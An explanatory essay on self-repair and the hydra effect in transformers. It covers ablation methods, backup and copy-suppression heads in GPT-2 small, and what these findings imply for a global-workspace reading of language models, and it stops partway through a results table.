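# Self-Repair and the Hydra Effect as Evidence Against a Single Bottleneck in Transformers

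## What ablation measures and what a workspace would require

Self-repair is a language model's tendency to preserve much of a prediction after an experimenter disables one of the parts that produced it. Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To learn what a part of the network does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they switch it off while the model runs and observe how the prediction changes. The change is often small, even when the part was clearly contributing to the prediction, because later parts change their own output and partly compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect when the missing part is a whole attention layer and a later attention layer contributes more in its place.

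In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) expected that removing a layer would reduce support for the model's answer by at least as much as the layer had contributed, and possibly more, because later layers that relied on it would also work less well. For most layers and prompts in the model they examined, the reduction was smaller than the layer's contribution. This is a problem for anyone who judges a part's importance by the damage its removal does.

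If a network can lose a part that supplies an answer and still give the answer, some would argue, then perhaps no part controls access to the output. That would count against a comparison some researchers draw between transformers and the human mind. Global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious thought, centers on a limited store that information must enter before the rest of the brain can make general use of it. Whether self-repair is evidence against such a store in a transformer depends on what an ablation measures and what the theory requires.

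### The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer then adds something to it. An attention layer consists of attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions into the stream at the current one. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) is a layer of neurons that processes each position separately. With z_l for the stream after layer l, a_l for what the attention layer adds and m_l for what the MLP layer adds, McGrath and colleagues write the update as

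z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Nothing in this rule overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, but the earlier contribution remains a term in the sum. After the last layer, L, the stream is simply the starting vector plus every output along the way:

z_L = z_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Two operations turn this total into a prediction. The first is a normalization, which in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned constant. The second is the unembedding, which multiplies the normalized vector by a fixed matrix that holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For example, the test set used by McGrath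 and colleagues includes the fact that Honus Wagner "professionally plays the sport of" baseball, and a model that completes this phrase correctly gives "baseball" the highest logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before comparing logits.

If we hold the normalization divisor at its value from the ordinary run, every step from z_L to the logits is linear. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "baseball" then splits into separate amounts, one from each head and each MLP layer, one from the starting vector, and sometimes a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect as its amount in this split, which measures how far the component's own output points in the direction that raises the token's logit. The direct effect is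 negative when the component lowers the logit.

Researchers differ in which score they divide among a model's components. Rushing and Nanda use the score of the correct next token, while McGrath and colleagues use that of the token with the highest predicted probability. Others use the difference between the scores of two candidate answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by projecting each head's output onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding directions. According to that paper, neither the scores of single heads nor their sum necessarily equals the effect of removing the heads, because the model's actual normalization is nonlinear and later components interact.

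### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else and then running the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, which removes what is specific to the current prompt and keeps what is common to all the inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the output the component produced when the model was run on a different text.

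The choice of ablation method affects the result. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation may sharply change the overall size of the residual stream, which then affects the final normalization. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it produces on another text. If that text is drawn at random from the training data, the replacement will seldom favour the token under study. But the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues got quite different results for the same layer with different replacement texts, so they used 15 alternative prompts, and the layer's contribution was near zero only on average. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object more generally that the conventional methods are all points on one scale, like doses of a drug, and that nobody has calibrated where each one falls.

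### Total effect, direct effect and the part that is repaired

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when the experimenter replaces a component's output and lets everything downstream respond. McGrath and colleagues compare it with the direct effect, using definitions borrowed from the study of causation. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same replacement but resets every other component to its output from the ordinary run, so the change can reach the logit only along the direct path through the sum. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the component's ordinary output but gives the components between it and the logit the values they would have under ablation.

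Direct and total effects can differ greatly. An early head may add nothing towards "baseball" itself but supply information about Wagner that later layers need. Its direct effect is then close to zero, while its total effect is large. Computation at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because an attention head must first move the information to the final position. A component in the last layer has almost nothing downstream, so its effect is mostly direct.

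Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two measurements:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Take a head whose direct effect on the correct token is 0.5. A resample ablation brings that contribution to about zero, so the change in direct effect is about −0.5. If no other part of the model reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made good three fifths of what the head had supplied. The same head could give other readings:

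| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | nothing downstream makes up the loss |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection: the token scores higher without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than a kind of repair. The signs reverse for a head that had been pushing the correct token down. Removing that head should raise the logit, so a response that keeps the logit near its old value is negative.

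The formula gives self-repair as the remainder of a subtraction. That remainder includes every change apart from the head's own contribution, whether it came from later heads, later MLP layers or the divisor in the final normalization. These changes can offset each other. If removing the head deprives later layers of information worth 0.4, while other later changes add 0.7, the result is again 0.3, the same as for a single response of that size. So a self-repair of zero does not establish that the network failed to respond, and a positive value does not show which part of the network caused it.

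*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures nearly the same thing in different terms. It defines repair as the difference between the model's actual output after an ablation and the output expected if later components had not responded. It reports repair in models from the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. The experiments did not remove equal contributions from each model, so the raw amounts of repair cannot be used to rank the families.

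### What global workspace theory claims

Global workspace theory began as a psychological account of conscious access, that is, of why people can report, remember and reason with only some of what their brains process. One can compare its functional claims with how a transformer works without deciding whether a machine has experiences.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. Baars and Franklin (2003) list as its first assumption that the brain is a collection of distributed, specialized networks. These networks work in parallel, and most of their activity never becomes conscious. They can interact through the workspace, which Baars compared to a classroom blackboard or a television station in a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009). He held that many of the specialized networks can compete for access to the workspace. Whatever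 enters it is broadcast to all the others. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) gives the central thesis that a perceptual content becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely in this way.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, turned the psychological scheme into a hypothesis about neurons. Their workspace is a population of cells with long-range connections, spread across many brain areas. Many specialized processors send signals to it, but only some get in at any moment, because descending connections from workspace neurons amplify some inputs and extinguish others. The active pattern also inhibits the remaining workspace neurons, so only one representation can be active in the workspace at a time, while several can coexist in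 the specialized processors.

Their computer simulation performs the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and has to name the ink. The simulated network managed plain colour naming and plain word reading without its workspace, using direct connections from input to response. When it had to name the ink against a conflicting word, it first made a run of errors, then went through varying patterns of workspace activity for about 30 trials, and finally settled on one that amplified the colour signal and suppressed the word. So in the theory's founding model, a good deal of behaviour bypasses the workspace. Information has to enter it for flexible, effortful use, but not for routine responses.

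The theory's proponents do not entirely agree on how much the workspace can hold. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, still allows only one mental object at a time, with attention as the last in a series of selections that controls entry. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, allow between one and four unrelated items. Both versions attribute the limit to competition, because contents that would broadcast at the same moment interfere with each other. The usual laboratory illustration is the attentional blink, in which people fail to see a second stimulus that arrives while they are still taking in a first.

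The neuronal version adds a claim about how information enters the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) describe simulations in which a brief stimulus sends a wave of activity up through a hierarchy of areas, with the size of the wave proportional to the stimulus. If the wave is strong enough, signals returning from the higher areas amplify it, and the whole network enters a self-sustaining state. They call this all-or-none transition ignition. Two simulated runs with an identical stimulus differed only in their background activity, but the wave died out in one and ignited in the other. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* requires that perceptual neurons represent the information explicitly, that the representation pass a threshold of strength and duration, and that the resulting assembly ignite.

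These accounts do not place the workspace in a single location. Dehaene and colleagues started from the observation that the brain has no single "cardinal area" to which all the others project. Mashour and colleagues call the workspace a distributed router, though they also describe the densely connected core of the cortex as a structural bottleneck. Baars and colleagues look for a functional hub, a capacity that different coalitions of regions can exercise at different times.

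The transformer architecture lacks some of this machinery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, argues for the comparison but acknowledges that a transformer has no clearly separable input processors and that any broadcast must happen in one forward pass, without loops that carry signals back. It reports some competition for entry to the workspace but leaves open whether this resembles ignition.

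### Three things a single gate could be

Here, a single gate is one stage or representation that content must pass through to influence the output. A head can have a large direct effect on the "baseball" logit without being necessary in this sense, if the same fact can reach the logit by another route. Experiments can distinguish influence from necessity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* pairs ablation with patching, which inserts a component's output from one run into another. It uses both because patching a set of heads may change the answer even when the rest of the network would have preserved that answer after the heads were removed.

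A gate must also be selective. A workspace in the sense of Baars or Dehaene admits only some contents, and a gate in a transformer would have to do the same. Everything a transformer computes about the next token has to end up in the final residual stream at the last position, so that vector is trivially unavoidable, but it isn't selective because it admits whatever any layer adds.

One candidate for the bottleneck is a single component, such as an attention head. The head would be a gate if some kind of content, such as the name that completes a sentence, could reach the logit only through it. The corresponding experiment replaces the head's output, which is one small term in the running sum.

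A larger candidate is a layer, which can mean all the heads at one depth, the MLP layer there, or both. Removing layer l deletes what it would have added to the stream (a_l, m_l, or both) but does not cut the stream at that depth. The earlier state z_(l−1) passes through unchanged, so later layers can still use the information that earlier layers put there.

The remaining candidate is a representational format rather than a location of that sort. The format is a set of directions in the residual stream that many components, at many depths, share to write and read information. The J-space, which the Anthropic paper identifies as workspace-like, is such a format, with one direction for each vocabulary token at each layer. To remove a format, an experimenter must remove the part of the stream that lies along the chosen directions, across a whole band of layers and regardless of which heads or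 neurons wrote it. A format could be a gate even in a network where every individual head is dispensable, provided the heads that substitute for one another all write their results in it.

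## What happens when a whole attention layer is removed

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across the hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies. Such a procedure removes components one after another and judges each one's importance by the resulting damage, which proved to be an unreliable measure in their model.

The model was a transformer with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, based on the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The prompts came from Counterfact, a set of factual statements that other researchers assembled to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each of the 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation, as in the Honus Wagner example, and stops before the answer. The team applied resample ablation to every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, and measured the effects at the final token position.

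The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, and outside the late layers the two were only weakly correlated. A large direct effect on a prompt therefore did not mean that removing the layer would do much harm to the model's output on that prompt.

### Comparing every layer before and after

McGrath and colleagues ran each prompt through the intact model and measured the direct effect of every layer. They then ablated one layer, ran the prompt again and repeated the measurements. Information in a transformer travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so the ablation can't change the layers before it. The ablated layer should have a direct effect of about zero. Any other difference between the two runs is a response to the ablation.

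In their first example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, which had been raising the answer's logit by a large amount. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less with layer 18 gone. The name "hydra effect" refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. McGrath and colleagues admit that the myth fits loosely, because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and on average the model still ends up worse off.

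McGrath and colleagues concluded that the layers of a language model are "relatively loosely coupled", since removing one changes only a few of the others, but their measurements support a narrower claim. A direct effect measures only what a layer adds along one token's direction, so the layer's output could be quite different in every other direction without changing the measurement. Layer 20 may also have rebuilt information that layer 18 normally passes on, which would keep the remaining layers steady. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility and say that only experiments with several ablations at once could settle it.

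In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped the layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time on ten mathematics problems and measured the change in the whole vector that each later layer adds. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed these vectors strongly. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though the second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction. Loose coupling therefore seems to describe the second half of a model better than the first. The smaller changes there are compatible with self-repair, because a small change in a long vector can be a large change along the one direction that makes "baseball" more likely.

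### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues add up the responses into what they call the compensatory effect. If k is the ablated attention layer and ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run, then

compensatory effect = Σ ΔDE(a_l) for l = k+1, …, L + Σ ΔDE(m_l) for l = k, …, L

The second sum starts at k because the MLP layer at depth k comes after the attention layer at the same depth and can respond to its removal. The definition has no separate term for the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda later measured how much that normalization contributes to self-repair.

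As a made-up example, suppose the ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the answer's logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.1, a gain of 0.6, and the combined contribution of the late MLP layers rises from −1.5 to −0.7, a gain of 0.8. The compensatory effect is the sum of these gains, 1.4, or 70% of the loss, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

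For each attention layer, the team then fitted a straight line across all the prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect of removing it. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation is from the layer's direct effect. The slope of the line measures how much of the lost effect is restored, with a slope of one meaning full restoration. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

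The pattern does not hold at either end of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so removing one takes away almost no direct contribution that later layers could restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

Which layers compensate also depends on the depth of the removed layer. When an earlier layer is removed, changes in later attention layers play a considerably larger part than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22 the response of the MLP layers is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the entire response comes from MLP layers that stop pushing the answer down. The most impressive number in the study therefore comes from a layer where the hydra effect in the strict sense, one attention layer contributing more after another is removed, has nearly vanished. McGrath and colleagues obscure this by sometimes using "hydra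 effect" for the whole response.

### Two ways to hide a loss

The distinction matters because the two kinds of response say different things about how information reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model. An input u sets the value of a component x, so that x = u in an ordinary run. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for everything downstream of x. An experimenter ablates x by setting it to zero. Which functions f would leave y exactly as it was?

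One answer is erasure, f = −x, where the downstream part always cancels x. The other is true self-repair, where f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u otherwise. With u = 3, the two work out as follows:

| Function | Run | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure | x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair | x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

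In both cases, the direct effect of x is 3 and the total effect of removing it is zero. But under erasure, the 3 never reached the output, and nothing replaces it after the ablation.

Real cancellation is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7 of that amount. If the first adds 1.0, together they add 0.3. If the first component is removed, the second may have nothing left to cancel, and the logit then falls by 0.3. Because the first component's direct effect was 1.0, the difference counts as 0.7 of self-repair, even though no part of the network has contributed anything new.

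Erasure can work from x alone, but self-repair has to produce u after x has gone, so it needs some path from the input that does not run through x. Only self-repair is therefore evidence of a second route to the answer. When an MLP layer merely stops opposing a token, the token may well stay in first place, but only because other layers were already supporting it in the intact run. The 70% figure combines both kinds of response, in proportions that vary with depth, so it does not measure the share of the answer that arrives by a different route.

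Even layer 20's increase can have more than one explanation. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the sum rises if one head starts to promote the token or if another stops suppressing it. Ablating whole layers does not show which of these happened. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes suppressing heads in GPT-2, which lower the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared before in the text.

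### Late MLP layers that lower the leading token

McGrath and colleagues found that the late MLP layers often suppress the token that is the model's best guess, and that they suppress it more strongly the more the attention layers have promoted it. They describe this as negative feedback and suggest that it might be a form of memory management, clearing material out of the residual stream.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports similar behaviour in the last layer of GPT-2, where certain heads and the MLP layer both suppress the answer. It explains this suppression as protection against overconfidence. Training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, and the final MLP layer may reduce that risk by pulling predictions towards the average for the training text. The paper calls its hypothesis about the MLP layer anecdotal because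 it tested only the GPT-2 family.

Suppression can also lower the probability of a correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied character-counting questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, intermediate layers held the right count, but the second-to-last MLP layer took about 4% of probability away from it, the final attention heads another 9%, and the final MLP layer another 8%.

Lowering a token's score counts as erasure only if the lowering depends on the earlier signal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence between neighbouring layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They first measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that consecutive layers add, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families the average was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed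 the one before. MLP layers did most of the reversing. The team then rescaled one layer's output before it reached the next layer. Doubling the output strengthened the opposition and shrinking it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output, the next layer's contribution changed direction to point partly the same way as the removed output, especially in the earlier layers.

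This result supports the general idea that later layers counteract earlier ones in proportion to what the earlier layers have written. It is weaker evidence that erasure and repair happen in the same layer. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the swing may have a separate cause. Their effect is also strongest in the first two thirds of the network and concerns the whole vector, whereas the erasure in Chinchilla occurs late and concerns one token's logit.

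### Later experiments on whole layers

Rushing and Nanda point out that the 2023 evidence comes from a single dataset and from removing entire layers, a drastic intervention. Later work has extended the evidence to other models, though mostly with different measurements.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers, attention and MLP together, from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi families, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but removing middle layers did little damage. They suggest that the first layer is part of the initial encoding of the tokens, so without it the rest of the network has no usable input.

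The same depth pattern appears in transformers that do not process language. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped layers in six models that make predictions from tables of data. They trained a separate decoder for each layer so they could track the drop in performance after a skipped layer and see whether later layers recovered it. Performance generally recovered when they skipped a middle or late layer, but not when they skipped the first. Two of the models tolerated losing early layers better than the other four. Both do a good deal of processing before the first transformer layer, which fits Lad and colleagues' explanation.

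These experiments show that the output survives, but not that any surviving layer changed its contribution. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows the difference most clearly. Ye trained small transformers with four layers of four heads to sort or reverse sequences of numbers, and picked out components that were rated as important based on training gradients but whose removal did little harm. On the sorting task, removing one of these components reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points.

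Ye overstates the joint damage in describing it as 14 times what the individual results predict, because the ratio compares the loss from removing several components with the average loss from removing one. The joint loss also varied from 10 points in one training run to 73 in another. Still, the components were clearly redundant in some sense, though this need not involve self-repair. If two components each push the right answer far enough ahead, either one can be removed without changing the answer, even if the other's output stays the same. Ye measured accuracy but not how the remaining components' outputs changed, so the experiment is evidence of redundancy but leaves open whether the hydra effect occurred.

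The closest thing to a replication comes from Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. Using public checkpoints from throughout the training of the language model OLMo-1B, they zeroed a layer's output and checked whether support for the correct token rose at the next layer. It did, at first in the deeper layers and later in training mainly in the middle ones. Because they looked only one layer ahead, they would have missed a response like the one in Chinchilla, where the compensating layer came two layers after the removed one.

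In much smaller models that Rohweder and colleagues trained themselves, the effect was clear when they removed single heads. It was weak when they removed whole layers, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They think removing a layer takes out several heads that could have stood in for one another. If so, experiments on whole layers may underestimate how much a network can compensate.

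### Dropout and other explanations

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed the first explanation for this ability. It had found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the heads that normally supply a name are removed, and it suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. A network trained this way might well cope with an ablation.

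DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or the related technique of skipping whole layers at random, and the hydra effect still appeared. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it might still strengthen it in models trained with dropout. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout helps to explain why GPT-2 withstands deletions better than Pythia, but they note that deleting a GPT-2 layer also removes fewer parameters. *Copy Suppression* also found its suppressing heads in Pythia, in a weaker form, but the Pythia models differ from GPT-2 in more than dropout. However, Patrawala and colleagues found no reversal between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Phi, and tentatively attribute its absence to dropout.

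Without dropout to explain it, the hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters, because it protects the model against damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that it might help during training. If gradient descent updates occasionally break a component, training would include a kind of "natural dropout", and networks that could withstand a broken layer would do better. They stress that this is a conjecture and report no test of it. They also mention superposition, the storage of many features in overlapping directions, as an alternative that others have suggested.

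Rushing and Nanda argue that at least some of a network's ability to compensate is a by-product of how it makes predictions in ordinary runs. On their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough prediction, and many layers reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails to do some task, the stream still carries a signal that the task is not done, and a later head that can do the same task responds to it. Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis, since some basic heads, such as those that look back at the previous token, do not seem to have any replacement.

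Rohweder and colleagues trace the redundancy to the training data. They trained identical transformers on two artificial languages, one generated by a grammar with nested documents, sentences and phrases, and the other a flat language in which each token depended only on the few tokens before it. The hydra effect appeared in the transformer trained on the grammar, where it was stronger than in OLMo-1B, but not in the one trained on the flat language. They argue that in structured text, several separate passages carry evidence about the same hidden fact, such as what kind of document it is. A network that learns to use each of these sources ends up with several parts that support the same prediction. On this account, the redundancy helps the intact model make predictions, and the network can acquire it without any component breaking during training.

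## Backup heads in the circuit that completes a name

Ablating whole layers does not show whether a later attention head has started supplying the answer or has only stopped opposing it. Researchers can distinguish the two in one small circuit because they know roughly what each of its attention heads does. A circuit is a group of components that together perform one task, and this one completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving.

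*Interpretability in the Wild* describes how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, chooses between two names to complete a sentence. The usual measure of success is the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

### How the circuit picks the name

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The researchers identified 26 attention heads that do something close to this. Some detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. Others pass this information to the last position in the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three heads, called name movers, then attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. They are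 heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the number before the point is the layer.

To test whether the name movers copy names in general, the researchers gave each one the representation of a single name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. The researchers called them negative name movers and speculated that they protect the model against confident mistakes.

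The next experiment removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names, so the name movers no longer indicated which name to output. The margin fell by only 5%, even though the name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads.

When the researchers measured the direct effects again, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative heads opposed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 slightly supported it. The researchers labelled eight of the newly prominent heads backup name movers. They chose heads that had no other role in the circuit and whose direct effect after the removal exceeded 2%, and they call the choice arbitrary.

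Four of the eight backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one prefers "John". The last attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, which also widens the margin in favor of "Mary".

Not all of the heads labeled as backups can be backups in the strict sense of heads that change their output when others fail. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the two earliest name movers, and every head in a layer reads the same input, so removing the name movers cannot change what these two heads write. At most, the final normalization rescales their output. They are better described as minor contributors that supported the right name all along.

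The backups also show that a circuit can reproduce a model's ordinary behaviour and still leave out heads that the model uses only when others fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore adds a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the two margins. The margins stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets that made the margins differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The 26 heads, including the eight backups, therefore do not account for everything the model can do when some of its heads are missing.

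### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* explains the behaviour of the negative heads, mainly through a detailed study of head 10.7. Its example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that the next word is "love", a word that already occurs in the phrase.
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
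3. The head then writes to the residual stream in a direction that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this description. When the researchers simulated a confident prediction of a single token, the head attended most strongly to that token for about 96% of the vocabulary. When they simulated attention to a single token, that token was among the ten the head lowered most for about 85% of the vocabulary. Ablating everything the head does except these steps preserved 76.9% of its effect on predictions across ordinary web text. So the head suppresses copying wherever it occurs, including in sentences about Mary and John, where the copied word happens to be correct.

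Removing the name movers therefore also removes the suppression. Normally they write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads respond by lowering its logit. Without the name movers, there is much less of a prediction to suppress. To test how far the name movers control this response, the researchers replaced the name movers' signal to the negative heads with one from a sentence containing other names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

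The researchers also calculated how much of the repair each later head explains. If x_c is the direct effect of head c on the margin in the intact model, and y_c is its direct effect once the name movers are gone, then

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the heads that come after the name movers. As a made-up example, suppose the negative heads together go from −2.0 to −0.8, a gain of 1.2, while the other later heads gain 1.8 in total. The negative heads' share is then 1.2 / 3.0, or 40%.

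The measured figure was 39%. It describes erasure that has ended rather than a new route to the answer.

The same mechanism links the two negative heads. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter removes head 10.7, head 11.10 tends to suppress the token more, so in this case the repair keeps the logit low.

### How the backup heads differ

Backup heads also respond to the name movers' output, but in the opposite way. *Copy Suppression* contrasts the two kinds of head:

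| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers write "Mary" | attend to "Mary" more | attend to "Mary" less |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | lower its logit | raise its logit |
| Without the name movers | attend less, so lower it less | attend more, so raise it more |

Part of the evidence comes from the model's weights. For 141 first names, the researchers calculated how a name mover's copy of a name would affect where each later head attends. The copy increased the negative heads' attention to that name and reduced the backup heads' attention to it. So in the intact model, the name movers suppress the backup heads' attention to the name, and removing the name movers ends that suppression.

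Most backup heads must respond mainly to something in the name movers' output other than the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary", but the paper does not identify what. That direction was the obvious candidate, since a strong signal there would mean that the name had already been supplied. But when the researchers deleted it from the name movers' output, before it could influence where later heads attend, most backup heads contributed about as much as before. The negative heads' response also depends only partly on this direction. This is a problem for any account in which a backup head simply detects that the answer is missing from the running prediction.

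Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, remeasured the same groups of heads and found that the negative heads affect the result at least as much as the backups do. On one sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.46 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.35. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Removing the name movers therefore lowered the margin by 1.52 when the backups were already gone, compared with 0.46 when they were in place.

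Across eight variants of the sentence, removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.30 with the negative heads in place and 2.13 without them. The name movers' effect depended more on the negative heads than on the backups in every variant, with both mean and zero ablation.

By this measure, copy suppression hides more of the name movers' importance than the backup heads do, but the 39% figure suggests that copy suppression accounts for a minority of the repair. The two results are compatible because the 39% is a share of the changes in direct effects after a single removal. Erramilli also removes the negative heads, and everything downstream of them can then respond, including some of the backup heads.

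### Why a dormant backup looks like an irrelevant head

Researchers found the backups only because they removed all three name movers together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) turn this step into a general method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They argue for it by considering an idealised backup that has no influence until another component fails. In the intact model, the usual measurements cannot distinguish such a head from one unrelated to the task.

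Their proof uses a simple construction. Let q be 1 while the name movers are present and 0 after their removal. Let b be the activity of a backup head, which is 1 normally and 0 if an experimenter ablates it. The answer receives support equal to

q + (1 − q) × b

A second head, n, is just as active as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

| Heads removed | Support for the answer |
|---|---|
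| none | 1 |
| backup b | 1 |
| irrelevant head n | 1 |
| name movers | 1 |
| name movers and n | 1 |
| name movers and b | 0 |

When the name movers are present, removing either head changes nothing. Gradient methods, which estimate how the output would respond to a tiny change in a head's activity, also fail, because the backup's gradient, 1 − q, is zero while the name movers are present. Only the last two rows distinguish the heads.

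The proof covers scores that depend on a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing only that head. A researcher might still discover the head's role by examining what it attends to or which other heads are active at the same time.

### The conditional co-ablation score

The method of Gong and colleagues ablates each candidate head twice. In the intact model, they record how removing the head changes the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They then remove the name movers, take the resulting logits as a new baseline and record how removing the candidate as well changes them. The conditional co-ablation score is

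score = size of the head's effect without the name movers − size of its effect with them

They measure effect size as the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average over prompts. An equal rise in every logit therefore gives an effect size of zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens contribute little.

The subtraction removes importance that the head already had, so a head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero, and one that matters less without them scores below zero. The method does not use the right answer, so a high score shows that a head has gained influence but not that this influence supports the right name.

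The difference between a head's two effects combines all of its interactions with the removed name movers, including those that involve two or three of them at once. Measuring the interaction with each name mover separately would take 567 runs of the model over the prompts instead of 283, and would still miss the interactions that involve more than one name mover.

### What the other heads did after the removal

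Gong and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small with 96 prompts in each of four random samples, using zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contributions of the heads changed far more:

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
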